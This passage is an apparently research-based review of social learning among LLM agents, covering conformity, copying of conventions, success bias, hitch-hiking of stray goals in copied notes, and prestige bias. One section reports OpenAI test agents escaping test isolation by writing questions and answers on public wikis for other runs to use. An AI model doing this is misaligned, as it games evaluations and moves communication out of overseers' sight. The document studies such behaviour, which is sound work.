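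A β above 1 does not guarantee full agreement. When everyone else agrees, an agent still dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has roughly N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any moment. The paper sets its threshold where that number drops below one, at β = (ln N)/2, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. By this measure, the largest group that could agree was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, the version by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia that Science Advances published in 2026, likewise gives a limit above 1,000 for advanced models.

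AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about that paper, compares these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 relationships a person can maintain. The comparison is loose because people have to remember who their acquaintances are and what they think, whereas the agents got a complete, current list every time.

The two laboratory studies also found different effects of group size. In the earlier one, β fell as groups grew, which is why large groups failed to agree. In the later one, which tested three models in groups of 20 to 500, β stayed level or rose slightly, and the models' own leanings weakened. If the later result holds more widely, larger populations would get stuck more easily. In a report by City St George's, the London university, on a separate study of group size, senior author Andrea Baronchelli says that no single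 number marks the change, because it depends on the model and on what the agents are deciding. A β measured with 50 agents is therefore a poor guide to a population of thousands.

Not all models follow the majority. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) tested 11 models in debates where agents first answer alone and then revise their answers after seeing the others'. The tasks, such as choosing between the letters O and I or assigning jobs to Jane and John, had no right answer. Okawa fitted a curve of the same family and found the strongest pull toward the majority in DeepSeek V3 and a clear pull in Llama. The GPT models had negative values, meaning they moved slightly away from the majority. This conflicts with the results for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5 mini, though the models and prompts were different.

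Okawa also found that raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, weakens a consensus, as does mixing different models. Groups of three identical agents reached final values of m between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on how strongly the experimenter biased them towards one answer, while mixed groups stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. The laboratory studies by De Marzo and colleagues used only identical agents, so their results may overstate how firmly a mixed population would hold to a majority.

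### Shared names without a tally

Agents can also settle on a convention without seeing what the whole population does. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in Science Advances in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent remembered only its last five turns, and the prompt never mentioned a wider population. With three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter by the fifteenth round.

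Chance is unlikely to explain the agreement. Under unbiased copying, the number of rounds needed for agreement grows with population size, so 200 agents should take about eight times as long as 24. In the experiment, both populations took about the same number of rounds. But the points gave agents a reason to match their partners, so the agreement doesn't show that they would follow a majority without that incentive. In a version with two letters, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and changed it 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Mismatched partners therefore usually swapped letters, which left each letter's share of the population unchanged. The movement towards agreement must come from how agents respond to longer histories.

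Those histories also produced a preference that single agents didn't have. Offered Q or M with an empty memory, the Llama agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. By their third turn, they chose it 56.3% of the time. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, while an agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. Whole populations then settled on M more often than on Q. A developer who tested one agent at a time would have found no preference and predicted that populations would settle on each letter equally often.

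Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter to populations that had already settled. The share of such agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in use, so a tipping point for AI agents in general has little meaning. In experiments with people that the paper cites, about 25% of a group was enough. With Llama 3.1 70B, populations that had settled on the weaker letter switched by themselves.

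### The wiki that test agents used

The field record came about by accident. OpenAI was testing agents on timed questions that required them to look up numbers on public statistics sites. In each run, an agent answered five or six variations of one question, with breaks of ten to ninety minutes between them, and the system then destroyed the agent's sandbox (the closed environment in which it ran). The agents discovered that a few small German wikis accepted edits from inside the sandbox. An agent that had reached the fourth question would write the questions and its answers on a wiki, so that an agent in another run still on the second could prepare.

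Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, credits the discovery to Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, who published the wikis' edit records on 4 September. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it.

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses those records, which contain 13,661 edits by 3,099 usernames, excluding three accounts that belonged to people. The analysis focuses on the 1,201 usernames that wrote at least once on a page about a test task. Half of the usernames were active for two hours or less, so agents could learn from earlier agents mainly through what those agents had left on the pages. Agents could find pages only by guessing a title or looking at a feed of the latest edits. Researchers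 can therefore reconstruct what an agent could see before it wrote, which is rarely possible with records of human behaviour.

The agents' first choice was which page to write on. A page that took up a fifth of the last 100 lines in the feed received about a fifth of the choices, and the fitted slope across all pages was 0.87. Pages that many agents had used also appeared often in the feed, so the researchers separated the two effects. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, those with ten lines in the feed attracted about eight times as many newcomers as those with one. Having more past writers made little difference once a page had a few, if the number of lines was similar. Agents responded to what was visible at that moment and showed no sign of looking for pages that had proved popular.

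The second choice was a username. Agents built names such as OpenAIResearchHelperMay08 from a small stock of parts. The 1,201 names contain 4,128 parts, only 256 of them distinct. If a fifth of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it. Names from further back had little influence. A version of the neutral model from research on baby names, in which agents copy from the last 30 names and have a 7% chance of inventing each part, gives 252 distinct parts and a similar spread of common and rare ones.

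That match is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because agents running on the same model could come up with "Agent" or "Research" independently. The paper says that the only thing distinguishing the parts that became popular was that somebody had used them first. But one of its examples is "OECD", which was common on 20 June, and the OECD was also a source of test questions, so agents may have chosen that name because they had the same task.

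The third choice was how to word a message. The researchers tracked 17 conventions that each had two competing forms, and compared each agent's first use with the forms already on the page.

| Kind of convention | Example | Slope | Part of the choice that ignores the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Typographic habits | "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed" | 0.86 | 0.28 |
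| Near-synonyms | "deadline" or "horizon" | 0.79 | 0.23 |

The page in front of an agent had the most influence on which form it used. In 348 cases, the majority form on the page differed from the majority form in recent uses elsewhere, and the agent followed the page 72% of the time. Even when an agent had previously used a different near-synonym from the one on the page, it switched to the page's form 77% of the time.

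### Proportional copying and the advantage of writing first

De Marzo and colleagues summarise the wording results in one rule. If ρ is the share of form A on the page, an agent writes A with probability

P = μA + (1 − μA − μB)ρ.

The two "floors", μA and μB, are the probabilities that the agent writes A or B regardless of what is on the page. Otherwise, the agent copies A or B in proportion to how often each appears on the page. For example, an agent that saw only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. The last column of the table shows the sum of the two floors, averaged over the conventions of each kind.

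This is a straight line with a slope below 1, whereas conformist bias requires a slope above 1 near an even split. If both floors are 0.1, an agent that sees form A in 60% of uses writes it with probability 0.58, so the majority shrinks slightly. Unlike a conformist curve, the line crosses the diagonal only once, at μA/(μA+μB), and the population moves towards that point from either side. The slope is below 1 because agents sometimes write out of habit. It isn't evidence that they avoid majorities, since the same rule applies to rare and common forms.

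Copying without a conformist bias can still give early writers a lot of influence. Only the floors pull a page away from its first form, and each new use has less effect as earlier uses accumulate. Suppose the first writer on a page uses "R4", later writers follow the rule, and the floors are equal and add up to 0.09. On average, "R4" will make up 92% of the first ten uses and 84% of the first hundred. If the floors add up to 0.28, as they do for typographic habits, the averages are 78% and 65%. Early writers therefore have the most influence over new terms, for which the model has no habit.

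This creates a security problem, since anyone who can edit a page before the agents arrive can choose the terms they use. De Marzo and colleagues extend the warning to procedures and claims about the right answer, but they measured only wording, names and choice of page. An agent may be much less likely to copy a wrong number than an odd abbreviation, particularly if it can look the number up.

The advantage also works differently from the one in the opinion experiments. Under a conformist curve, a late minority makes no lasting gain until it passes the tipping point, and then it takes over. On the wiki, if a latecomer added 30 uses of "#4" to a page with 30 uses of "R4", the next writer would be about equally likely to use either. Adding ten would also shift the odds toward "#4", but by less. Removing the added uses later would undo most of their effect, unless other agents had already copied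 them.

### What might explain the difference

When three quarters of the visible uses or opinions are on one side, a laboratory agent with β = 2 and no leaning toward either side joins the majority 88% of the time. Under the wiki rule, an agent joins the majority about 73% of the time for coined names and 68% for typographic habits, if the floors are equal.

The most obvious difference is that the laboratory prompt contained almost nothing except other agents' opinions, in a format that made them easy to count, while a wiki page contained questions, answers and instructions, to which the wording was incidental. The same model could produce either result. An agent that counts a list and goes with the larger side produces an S-curve. An agent that picks up whichever form it happens to notice while writing about something else produces a straight line, because it notices each form about as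 often as the form occurs.

The two settings also involved different kinds of choices. The laboratory prompt told agents to support one of two positions, and an agent with no other information has only the number of supporters to go by. An agent writing on the wiki had a practical reason to match the page, since other agents needed to understand the message, but no reason to check how the whole population used capital letters.

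A third possible explanation is that the studies used different models. The wiki agents all came from OpenAI, and Okawa found weak or negative majority following in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but the opinion study found that a sizeable minority of opinion pairs could trap GPT-5 mini. That study also turned off or minimized step-by-step reasoning in its models, and agents that reason before answering might weigh a majority differently.

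Measurement problems could explain part of the gap. Nobody logged what the wiki agents read. If some of them never looked at the page or the feed, their choices would flatten the line and could hide a mild conformist bias. Fortune (2026) reports that agents tried other venues before and after the period the original report covered, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes more sites that volunteers found. The records may therefore omit some of what the agents had seen. Shared tasks have the opposite effect, since they make agents on the same page write alike without copying.

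The slopes alone are not a strong test either, because many pages were nearly uniform and the curves barely differ at the two ends. A straight line from one end of the β = 2 curve to the other has a slope of 0.96, about the same as the slope for coined names. Sorting the uses by the form's share on the page gives better evidence for proportional copying, because the averages rise almost along the diagonal. However, two uses on the same page were more likely to match than two uses on different pages by 0.19, while the proportional model predicts 0.15. This is mild evidence against proportional copying, since a weak conformist bias would widen that gap, but shared tasks would widen it too.

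An experiment could separate these explanations by showing one model the same shares both as a list and as a page of ordinary notes, and asking it each time for an opinion and a choice of words. If the S-curve appeared only with the list, format would be the cause. Until someone runs this test, it is safest to expect conformist bias where agents see a tally, as in a vote, and something closer to proportional copying where they read one another's notes.

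Neither study measured adopted goals. The laboratory study recorded at most stated views, because agents had no task in which to act on them. The wiki analysis covered where agents wrote, what they called themselves and how they phrased things. Their aim of passing the test came from the test itself. Helping other runs is the closest thing to a goal that agents might have picked up from the pages. But the records leave out agents that read the pages and wrote nothing, so nobody can calculate how much reading the pages raised an agent's likelihood of helping.

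## Success bias and the copying of those who do well

A learner with a success bias prefers to copy individuals who visibly do well. This learner needs to see other people's results, while a conformist needs to know only how many people hold a variant. In payoff bias, the most exact form of success bias, the observed payoff determines the probability of copying. The payoff can be money, points, health or anything else that learners can compare.

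A newcomer who cares about health can use other people's results in two ways. She might compare the two diets, conclude that vegetarians are healthier, and become one. This is a kind of content bias, because she copies a variant for its benefits. Or she might show success bias by copying the healthiest resident, which could mean taking over his diet, his bedtime and his taste in shoes. *Model 19*, from the same tutorial as *Model 4*, draws this distinction between copying traits and copying individuals. It matters because only a learner who copies individuals can pick up habits that had nothing to do with their success. Other authors are less strict about the distinction. According to Hong, the literature has used "payoff bias", "success bias" and "indirect bias" for the same thing, and some recent models apply "payoff bias" to a choice among traits.

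### From payoff differences to a recursion

Suppose variants A and B yield payoffs πA and πB. In each round, every learner meets one random person and compares payoffs. If the other person did better, she switches to that person's variant with probability s times the difference, where s is small enough to keep this probability below 1. Otherwise she keeps her current variant. The economist Karl Schlag called this kind of rule proportional imitation.

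If A pays more, the only learners who switch are holders of B who meet a holder of A. They make up a share p(1−p) of the population, and each switches with probability s(πA−πB), so

p′ = p + s·p(1−p)(πA−πB).

If B has the higher payoff, the same formula gives a loss. Suppose that vegetarians score 6 on some measure of health, meat-eaters score 5, and s = 0.2. A vegetarian share of 0.1 then rises to 0.118, exactly as it did under a simple preference with B = 0.2. But a payoff difference can change sign. If the vegetarians' score fell to 4, their share would start to shrink, even though nobody's taste had changed.

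In practice, luck affects payoffs too, and some learners will abandon the better variant after meeting a lucky holder of the worse one. Under proportional imitation these errors cancel out on average, because learners switch more often over large differences than small ones. They need not cancel out among cruder learners, who always copy anyone who did better. Suppose that a safe method always yields 10, while a risky one yields 11 six times in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 6.6. The risky method does better in 60% of comparisons, so it spreads among crude learners. Proportional imitators rarely switch over a difference of 1 and often switch over a difference of 10, so the safe method spreads among them.

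Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, use a smoother rule for some of their simulated agents. An agent with payoff πi that meets one with payoff πk switches with probability

1/(1 + e^(−δ(πk−πi))),

where δ measures how strongly payoffs count. Agents sometimes switch to a variant that did worse, but they switch to a better one more often. Subtracting one flow from the other gives a net gain for A of p(1−p) tanh[δ(πA−πB)/2]. For small differences, this is the earlier formula with s = δ/2.

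The resemblance to natural selection becomes clear when the formula includes the population's average payoff, π̄ = pπA + (1−p)πB. Since πA − π̄ equals (1−p)(πA−πB), the change in A's share is

p′ − p = s·p(πA − π̄).

A variant therefore grows if its holders do better than average, at a rate proportional to their lead. Biologists use the same equation, the replicator equation, with numbers of offspring in place of payoffs. In *Model 4*, learners choose demonstrators in proportion to payoff, which gives almost the same result. If holders of A earn 1+s and holders of B earn 1, then A's share p becomes p′ = p(1+s)/(1+sp), so a share of 0.1 rises to 0.1176 when s = 0.2. The analogy with biology is limited because cultural evolution depends on whatever learners take for success, so a variant can spread this way even if it harms its holders in some respect that learners don't compare.

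Some payoff rules don't drive out the worse variant. Hong models learners who observe several people and weigh each variant partly by its number of holders and partly by its payoff. Without conformity, a variant's payoff adds the same weight whether the variant is rare or common, which helps rare variants persist. If the payoffs are 3 and 2 and learners observe many people, the population settles with about 60% holding the better variant.

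### Hitch-hiking

The second half of *Model 4* shows that success bias can spread a neutral trait by accident. Each of 10,000 simulated agents has two traits. The first is A or B, and A raises an agent's payoff by 10%. The second is X or Y and has no effect on payoff. Each learner picks one agent to copy, with probability proportional to payoff, and takes both traits from it. At the start, only 1% of agents have A. Nine agents in ten have X if they have A and Y if they have B, and the rest get X or Y at random.

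Over 150 rounds, A spreads to everyone and X to nearly everyone. The tutorial calls this cultural hitch-hiking. X drifts if the two traits are unconnected at the start, and neither trait gains if A has no payoff advantage.

The size of the effect follows from the starting shares. At first, 95% of the agents with A also have X, compared with 5% of those with B, so X's total share is about 6%. Copying both traits together leaves the 95% and the 5% unchanged on average, and X can gain only as agents with A replace agents with B. If q is the share with X, then

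q′ − q = (0.95 − 0.05)(p′ − p).

Each percentage point that A gains adds 0.9 points to X, which ends at about 95%.

The tutorial's everyday example is a fan who copies a footballer's tattoos or hairstyle. This can be reasonable, because working out which of a successful person's habits caused the success can take more effort than copying them all. *Model 4* suggests this as one reason why human culture contains useless and even harmful traits.

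A mildly harmful trait can also hitch-hike, although its success may be temporary. Suppose X lowers payoff by 0.02 while A still raises it by 0.1, with the same starting shares. X rises from 6% to about 73% in the first 95 rounds. By then, enough agents have A without X for their slightly higher payoffs to reverse the trend, and X falls to about 7% by round 300. If no agent had A without X at the start, nobody could copy the better combination, and X would stay.

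Something similar could happen among AI agents. Suppose an agent repairs a fault that several others had failed to fix. Its working notes describe the method and also contain the line "keep computing costs as low as possible in all future work". A second agent copies the whole file because the first one finished its task, so it copies this instruction too, although the instruction contributed nothing to the repair. The second agent has adopted a goal if it keeps the file in its saved memory and economises in later sessions.

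Applying *Model 4* to AI agents is an inference, because the model contains no language models or goals and its learners copy perfectly. An agent might instead rewrite the notes, drop the line as irrelevant, or keep it and never act on it. Still, the arithmetic suggests that an aim that slightly hinders the work will persist if every available copy of the method includes it, and that even one copy without the aim would give selection something better to favour.

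Boyd and Richerson also considered learners who copy the standard of success along with the trait. A fan who copies both the footballer's tattoo and his liking for tattoos will look for more heavily tattooed people to copy next. Under some conditions, the trait and the preference drive each other to extremes. Notes can pass on a standard in the same way, though this too is an extrapolation from a model of people. If one agent writes that the best run is the cheapest one, another agent that accepts this may prefer the notes of whoever spent least.

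### Why copying won the 2010 tournament

Copying can help learners even when they cannot tell who is doing well. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell et al., 2010) describes a contest with a €10,000 prize for the best strategy for combining copying with trial and error. It received 104 entries, mostly from academics. The strategies controlled simulated agents facing a "bandit", a standard model of a gambling machine with many arms. Each of its 100 arms represented a behaviour with its own payoff, which could change at any time.

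In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

- Innovate revealed the exact payoff of a random behaviour that the agent did not yet know.
- Observe showed what one or more other agents were doing and what it paid, with some error.
- Exploit performed a known behaviour and was the only move that earned anything.

Agents died at random, and the more successful ones left more offspring, which usually inherited the parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population late in the simulation. All entries first competed in pairs, and then the best ten competed together.

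Strategies that did more of their learning by Observe tended to score better. The winner, discountmachine, hardly ever used Innovate, even though each move took one round, and it gave less weight to older information. Strategies that spent too many rounds learning did badly because they earned nothing in those rounds. The best strategies learned in short bursts when payoffs fell, a sign that the environment had changed.

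Copying won because an agent that plays Exploit usually performs the best behaviour it knows, so observers see a selected sample. Payoffs in the tournament followed an exponential distribution. If its mean is 1, Innovate finds a behaviour worth 1 on average. Ignoring errors and recent changes, an observer watching an agent that knows three such behaviours sees the best of them, which is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.8, on average. The observer gets this benefit even from a random demonstrator, so copying could succeed in the tournament although agents could not identify one another and seek out successful individuals.

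The tournament provides a baseline of strategies that people designed, but it doesn't measure how people copy. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several research groups have found that people copy less than would maximise their payoffs. In a 100-question online quiz described in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, participants who could see others' success, or how often those others had been copied, scored higher if they copied more. Yet of 225 participants across all conditions, 155 copied on fewer than ten questions, including 68 who never copied.

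### Language models in a version of the tournament

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) adapted the tournament for language models. Ten agents played a 25-armed bandit for 100 rounds, and each arm's average payoff stayed fixed. In each round, an agent could look at which arm one peer had just pulled and the resulting reward, and then had to pull an arm itself. There was no separate Innovate move, since every pull earned a reward and provided information. Looking used tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Each agent could generate up to 4,096 tokens per round to choose whom to observe and to pull an arm, and it earned nothing in a round without a valid pull.

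A simple algorithm confirmed that observing peers could improve results. It chose between relying on itself and observing a particular peer, favoring sources that had done well and those it had tried less. Over 100 rounds, it earned about 26 points more per agent than the same algorithm without peers, but the three language models did not clearly benefit from having peers.

| Model | Change in total reward with peers | Change in reward per token |
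|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −52% |

Only the fall in GPT-OSS's reward per token remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Jha and colleagues compared populations that had used equal numbers of tokens, none of the three differed reliably from agents working alone.

Jha and colleagues attribute this to two problems. The populations explored too little, because agents kept to the good arms they could see and stopped trying the rest. Agents also used up their tokens deliberating about whether to observe others and which ones. Qwen agents with access to peers managed to pull an arm in 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for those alone. In 93% of comparable cases, the arm that GPT-OSS agents copied was better than any they had found themselves, so bad choices of what to copy don't explain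 the result.

The researchers then tried to fix each problem. Reserving half the tokens for the pull raised Qwen's completion rate by about 20 percentage points. Forcing agents to try an unfamiliar arm in 15% of their turns made GPT-OSS populations explore more. Neither change gave agents with peers a reliable advantage over agents that received the same help but worked alone. The agents still seem to have trouble weighing what others have found against what remains worth trying. But all three models are small, and stronger ones may do better.

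A second experiment is closer to the working-notes example. Groups of five agents, running on GPT-OSS-120B or GLM-5.3-Flash, wrote and revised skill files, which are instructions for solving a type of task. Over 49 rounds, an agent could revise a file, test one, keep what it had, or copy the file a peer had last used, along with its score. At equal cost, the groups again did no better than agents working alone, though GLM agents improved sooner and GPT-OSS agents used a third fewer tokens while learning.

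Copying reduced the variety of files. Jha and colleagues traced every file back to the first revision it came from. On average, the five files that a GPT-OSS group used at the end descended from a single first revision, compared with almost five when agents worked alone. For GLM, the figures were 2.3 in groups and five alone. Many files had also passed from one agent to another and been revised further. A stray aim in a first revision that all the final files descended from could therefore have reached the whole group, although later revisions could have removed it. The files contained procedures for following instructions, and the experiment did not test whether any aims spread.

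The same experiment suggests why choosing successful peers to copy may stop being useful. An algorithm that chose whom to copy by past results did not clearly outperform one that chose at random, possibly because high-scoring files had already spread and left everyone with nearly the same score, so that πA−πB in the recursion was close to zero. It is unknown whether the language models themselves favoured successful peers. The prompts always listed peers in the same order, so a preference for one peer could equally have been a preference for a position in the list.

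### Copying that is weakly tied to results

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeats an experiment that Mason and Watts ran with people. Groups of sixteen agents searched a 101-by-101 grid for the highest payoff over fifteen rounds. Before each move, an agent saw its own past choices and payoffs and those of three neighbours in a fixed network. The language-model agents all ran on GPT-OSS-120B. For comparison, other groups used a statistical search method that estimates payoffs across the grid from everything seen so far.

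The study counted a move as copying if it landed within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice. It then calculated how strongly an individual's copying rate was related to its payoff, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Searchers | Copying rate | Correlation of copying with payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, default prompt | 77% | 0.25 |
| Language models told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 |
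| Statistical search | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 |
| People in the original experiment | 54% | 0.69 |

The language models copied most, and their copying was least related to how well they did. He and colleagues conclude that the agents largely imitated positions with little regard for the payoffs. If so, their success bias was weak, even though the prompt included every neighbour's payoff.

The measure is indirect, however. Under the default prompt, almost every agent began at the exact centre of the grid, so an agent that barely moved in the second round would count as a copier without having copied anyone. By the last round, the agents were typically two or three cells apart, so nearly any move close to an agent's own last choice would look like copying. When nearly everyone copies nearly all the time, there is also little variation from which to estimate a correlation across individuals. The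 people also searched different grids from the agents. A stronger test would show an agent the same neighbours twice, with their payoffs swapped the second time, and check whether its choice followed the neighbour with the higher payoff.

In the fishery simulations, Gupta and colleagues removed the agents' sources of guidance one at a time. Agents shared a stock of fish that could recover only if they limited their catch, and a run ended when the stock collapsed or an agent starved. The simple simulated agents copied more successful peers by the formula given earlier, while the language-model agents received a description of some peers' actions and results, with no formula for how to use it. In the full version, agents also proposed and voted on a shared fishing rule.

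Agents that saw peers' results but had no vote lasted 17.6 rounds on average, hardly longer than the 16.2 rounds of agents with neither. Agents with only the vote lasted 27.1 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents without a common rule may have imitated short-term winners. Overfishing brings larger catches until the fish run out, so agents that judge by current catches will copy those that overfish. But since nobody recorded whether or whom the agents imitated, the result can't show how strong their success bias was.

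### When people do the selecting

Successful variants can spread among agents that have no success bias, because people can make the choices a success-biased learner would make. A user can keep the agent that finished the job and drop the one that failed. A developer can start new agents from the notes of the best run, and a company can fund more copies of whatever works.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment on cooperation with this kind of selection built into its design. Groups of twelve agents played a game in which each agent repeatedly decided how much of its money to give to another, who received twice that amount. After twelve rounds, the program kept the richer half and discarded the rest. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies. The experiment ran for ten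 generations. The agents never chose whom to learn from, since the new ones saw only the winners the experimenters had kept.

Such selection can work quickly. Suppose that a strategy always places its holder in the top half, and that new agents copy the survivors at random, with no bias. On average, the strategy's share doubles each generation, from one agent in twelve to two, then four, then eight, and it takes over the whole group in the fourth generation.

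In the experiment, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average over the generations, those on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those on GPT-4o became less generous. These models are now old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest, and the reasons for the differences are more instructive. Selecting the richest agents can reward meanness, since an agent that keeps its money while others give may end up ahead of them, even if the group earns less. In the most successful Claude run, the survivors gave more than the discarded agents in six of the ten generations, compared with only two in the corresponding GPT-4o run.

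Selection may not have been the main cause. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the ones they had read, while new GPT-4o agents wrote less generous ones. Vallinder and Hughes say another experiment would be needed to separate the effects of this tendency from those of selection. All the agents were also assigned the same goal, to end with as much as possible, so the experiment was about strategies for reaching a goal, not whether agents adopt new goals.

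Vallinder and Hughes expect selection outside the laboratory as well, because users and developers will favour agents that do their tasks effectively. This could lead to hitch-hiking even if no agent prefers a successful peer. An operator who judges agents by finished work may copy the best one's notes to fifty others without reading them, and any aim in those notes would be copied too. This is again an inference, but the operator can take a simple precaution by extracting the method from the notes, checking it, and giving the new agents only that method and their original instructions.

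## Prestige bias and deference to more capable agents

Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people to whom others defer, or who carry marks of standing such as a title, whether or not the learner can see their results. A newcomer often can't see who is doing well. For example, a diet's effects on health take years to appear, and residents' medical results are private. For an AI agent, the mark of standing might be a label identifying a message's sender as a specialist or a more capable model. A capable agent can also influence others without such a label, so a study of prestige among AI agents has to rule out other sources of influence.

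### How deference becomes a cue

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White set out the standard account in *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), starting from success bias. Suppose one resident cooks vegetarian food far better than anyone else. Recipes leave out much of what he does, so people have to spend time in his kitchen to learn from him. He gains nothing from their company and could send them away, so they offer him deference in return. They praise him in public, listen when he talks, do him small favours and excuse him from tedious duties. The best cooks receive the most deference.

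Everyone can see who receives this deference, so a newcomer who has never tasted the food can choose a teacher by watching whom the others listen to. This takes far less time than comparing the cooks herself. Natural selection would favour learners who use this shortcut as long as earlier learners chose reasonably well.

The shortcut can also preserve a mistake. Suppose half of all newcomers choose between two cooks by tasting the food, and pick the better cook 70% of the time. The other half join the cook with the larger following. If the better cook is ahead, he attracts 85% of newcomers (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5). But if the worse cook gets ahead early, she attracts 65% (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) and is likely to stay ahead. In this example, misplaced prestige tends to last whenever more than about 29% of newcomers rely on the size of the following alone.

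In the last step of the account, a successful person gains influence in other matters too. As in hitch-hiking, learners copy more than the habits behind his success, and those who want to stay in his favour have a further reason to agree with him. The cook's views on money or child-rearing may then spread although he has no skill in either. Prestige can extend this effect to learners who have never seen his success.

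### Prestige, dominance and success

Henrich and Gil-White distinguish prestige from dominance, which is rank gained through force or the threat of force. Their example of prestige without dominance is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could not have intimidated anyone physically. People freely seek out those with prestige and watch them closely, but tend to keep their distance from dominant people and avoid their gaze.

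The distinction affects what spreads. A resident who gives up meat because a bully demands it may go back to eating it when the bully leaves, whereas one who gives it up because she admires the cook is more likely to continue when he isn't there and to pass the habit on. An observer who sees only that low-ranking people do what high-ranking people want cannot tell whether they do it because of coercion or admiration.

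Prestige bias also differs from success bias, because the learner can go by how others treat a person, or by his title, instead of by his results. An experimenter can separate the two biases by showing learners a respected cook whose food is poor. Prestige bias differs from conformist bias because the learner counts a person's followers instead of the people who hold a variant. A variant held by one person would be at a severe disadvantage among conformists, but it can spread quickly if that person is widely admired.

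### What tests with people support

In *Prestige-Biased Social Learning* (2019), Ángel Jiménez and Alex Mesoudi reviewed nearly two decades of research on prestige bias and found mixed evidence that people use it.

Some of the clearest support for prestige bias comes from young children. Chudek and colleagues (2012) showed three- and four-year-olds two adults. Bystanders watched one adult for ten seconds and ignored the other. The odds that a child would learn from the watched adult were more than twice as high as for the ignored one. The children had no information about either adult's success, and bystanders' attention is close to the cue that Henrich and Gil-White described.

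Atkisson, O'Brien and Mesoudi (2012) had adults design virtual arrowheads for a hunting game. Participants preferred to learn from people whose designs others had looked at longer. They relied on viewing time about as much as on the hunters' scores, even though the scores were more useful. In the online quiz from *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, participants turned to frequently copied players mainly when they could not see one another's scores. This result fits the theory better, since people are supposed to use prestige when they lack information about success.

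Other experiments found no effect of prestige. Acerbi and Tehrani (2018) asked people to choose between quotations attributed to famous or unknown authors, and the famous names made no detectable difference. People may have chosen the quotations they liked better, regardless of the name attached.

The evidence on spillover is also mixed. Henrich and Broesch (2011) studied fishing, yam growing and the use of medicinal plants in Fijian villages, and found that villagers preferred to learn from people they considered successful or knowledgeable, even when that success was in another of these domains. But in the experiment with children, an adult who had drawn attention while using tools had more influence over how children used tools and none over what they chose to eat. A reputation may therefore carry over to related domains but not to all domains.

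### Three ways a capable agent can prevail

If two AI agents disagree about whether a program needs an expensive test and the more capable agent gets its way, we cannot tell why from the outcome alone.

| Source of influence | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | The other agent defers to a label such as "specialist" | Keep the message and change the label |
| Arguments | The other agent finds the reasons convincing | Keep the label and change the reasons |
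| Firmness | The capable agent sticks to its position for longer, and the other gives way | Hide who is speaking and leave out the reasons |

One agent may prevail over another because of its standing, its reasons or its firmness, but only deference to standing is prestige bias. An agent persuaded by the reasons in a message is responding to its content, and would do the same if the message were unsigned. A firm agent can prevail even if the other agent has no opinion of it. These three influences can occur together, particularly in free conversation, where a capable agent may announce its role, argue well and refuse to change its position.

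### What an expert label adds

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, isolated the effect of describing a dissenting assistant as a specialist. They gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. Each model answered, then reconsidered the question under three conditions. The prompt either only invited it to reflect, said that another assistant disagreed, or said that an assistant "specialized in the domain" disagreed. Neither assistant gave reasons.

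GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when the specialist disagreed, compared with 10.0% when the other assistant was anonymous. The label therefore made a bare contradiction about 1.7 times as likely to overturn a correct answer. The other models responded differently:

| Model | Effect of the label on reversals | Effect of the label on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +6.9 points | −5.2 points |
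| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.2 | −3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +5.0 | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.9 | +2.4 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash abandoned a smaller share of its correct answers when the specialist disagreed (10.2%, down from 12.6%), possibly because the mention of a specialist prompted it to read the excerpt again. Claude Sonnet 4 also abandoned a smaller share on the medical and scientific questions, and its overall increase came from the legal ones. A single figure for a model's prestige bias can therefore hide opposite responses in different subjects.

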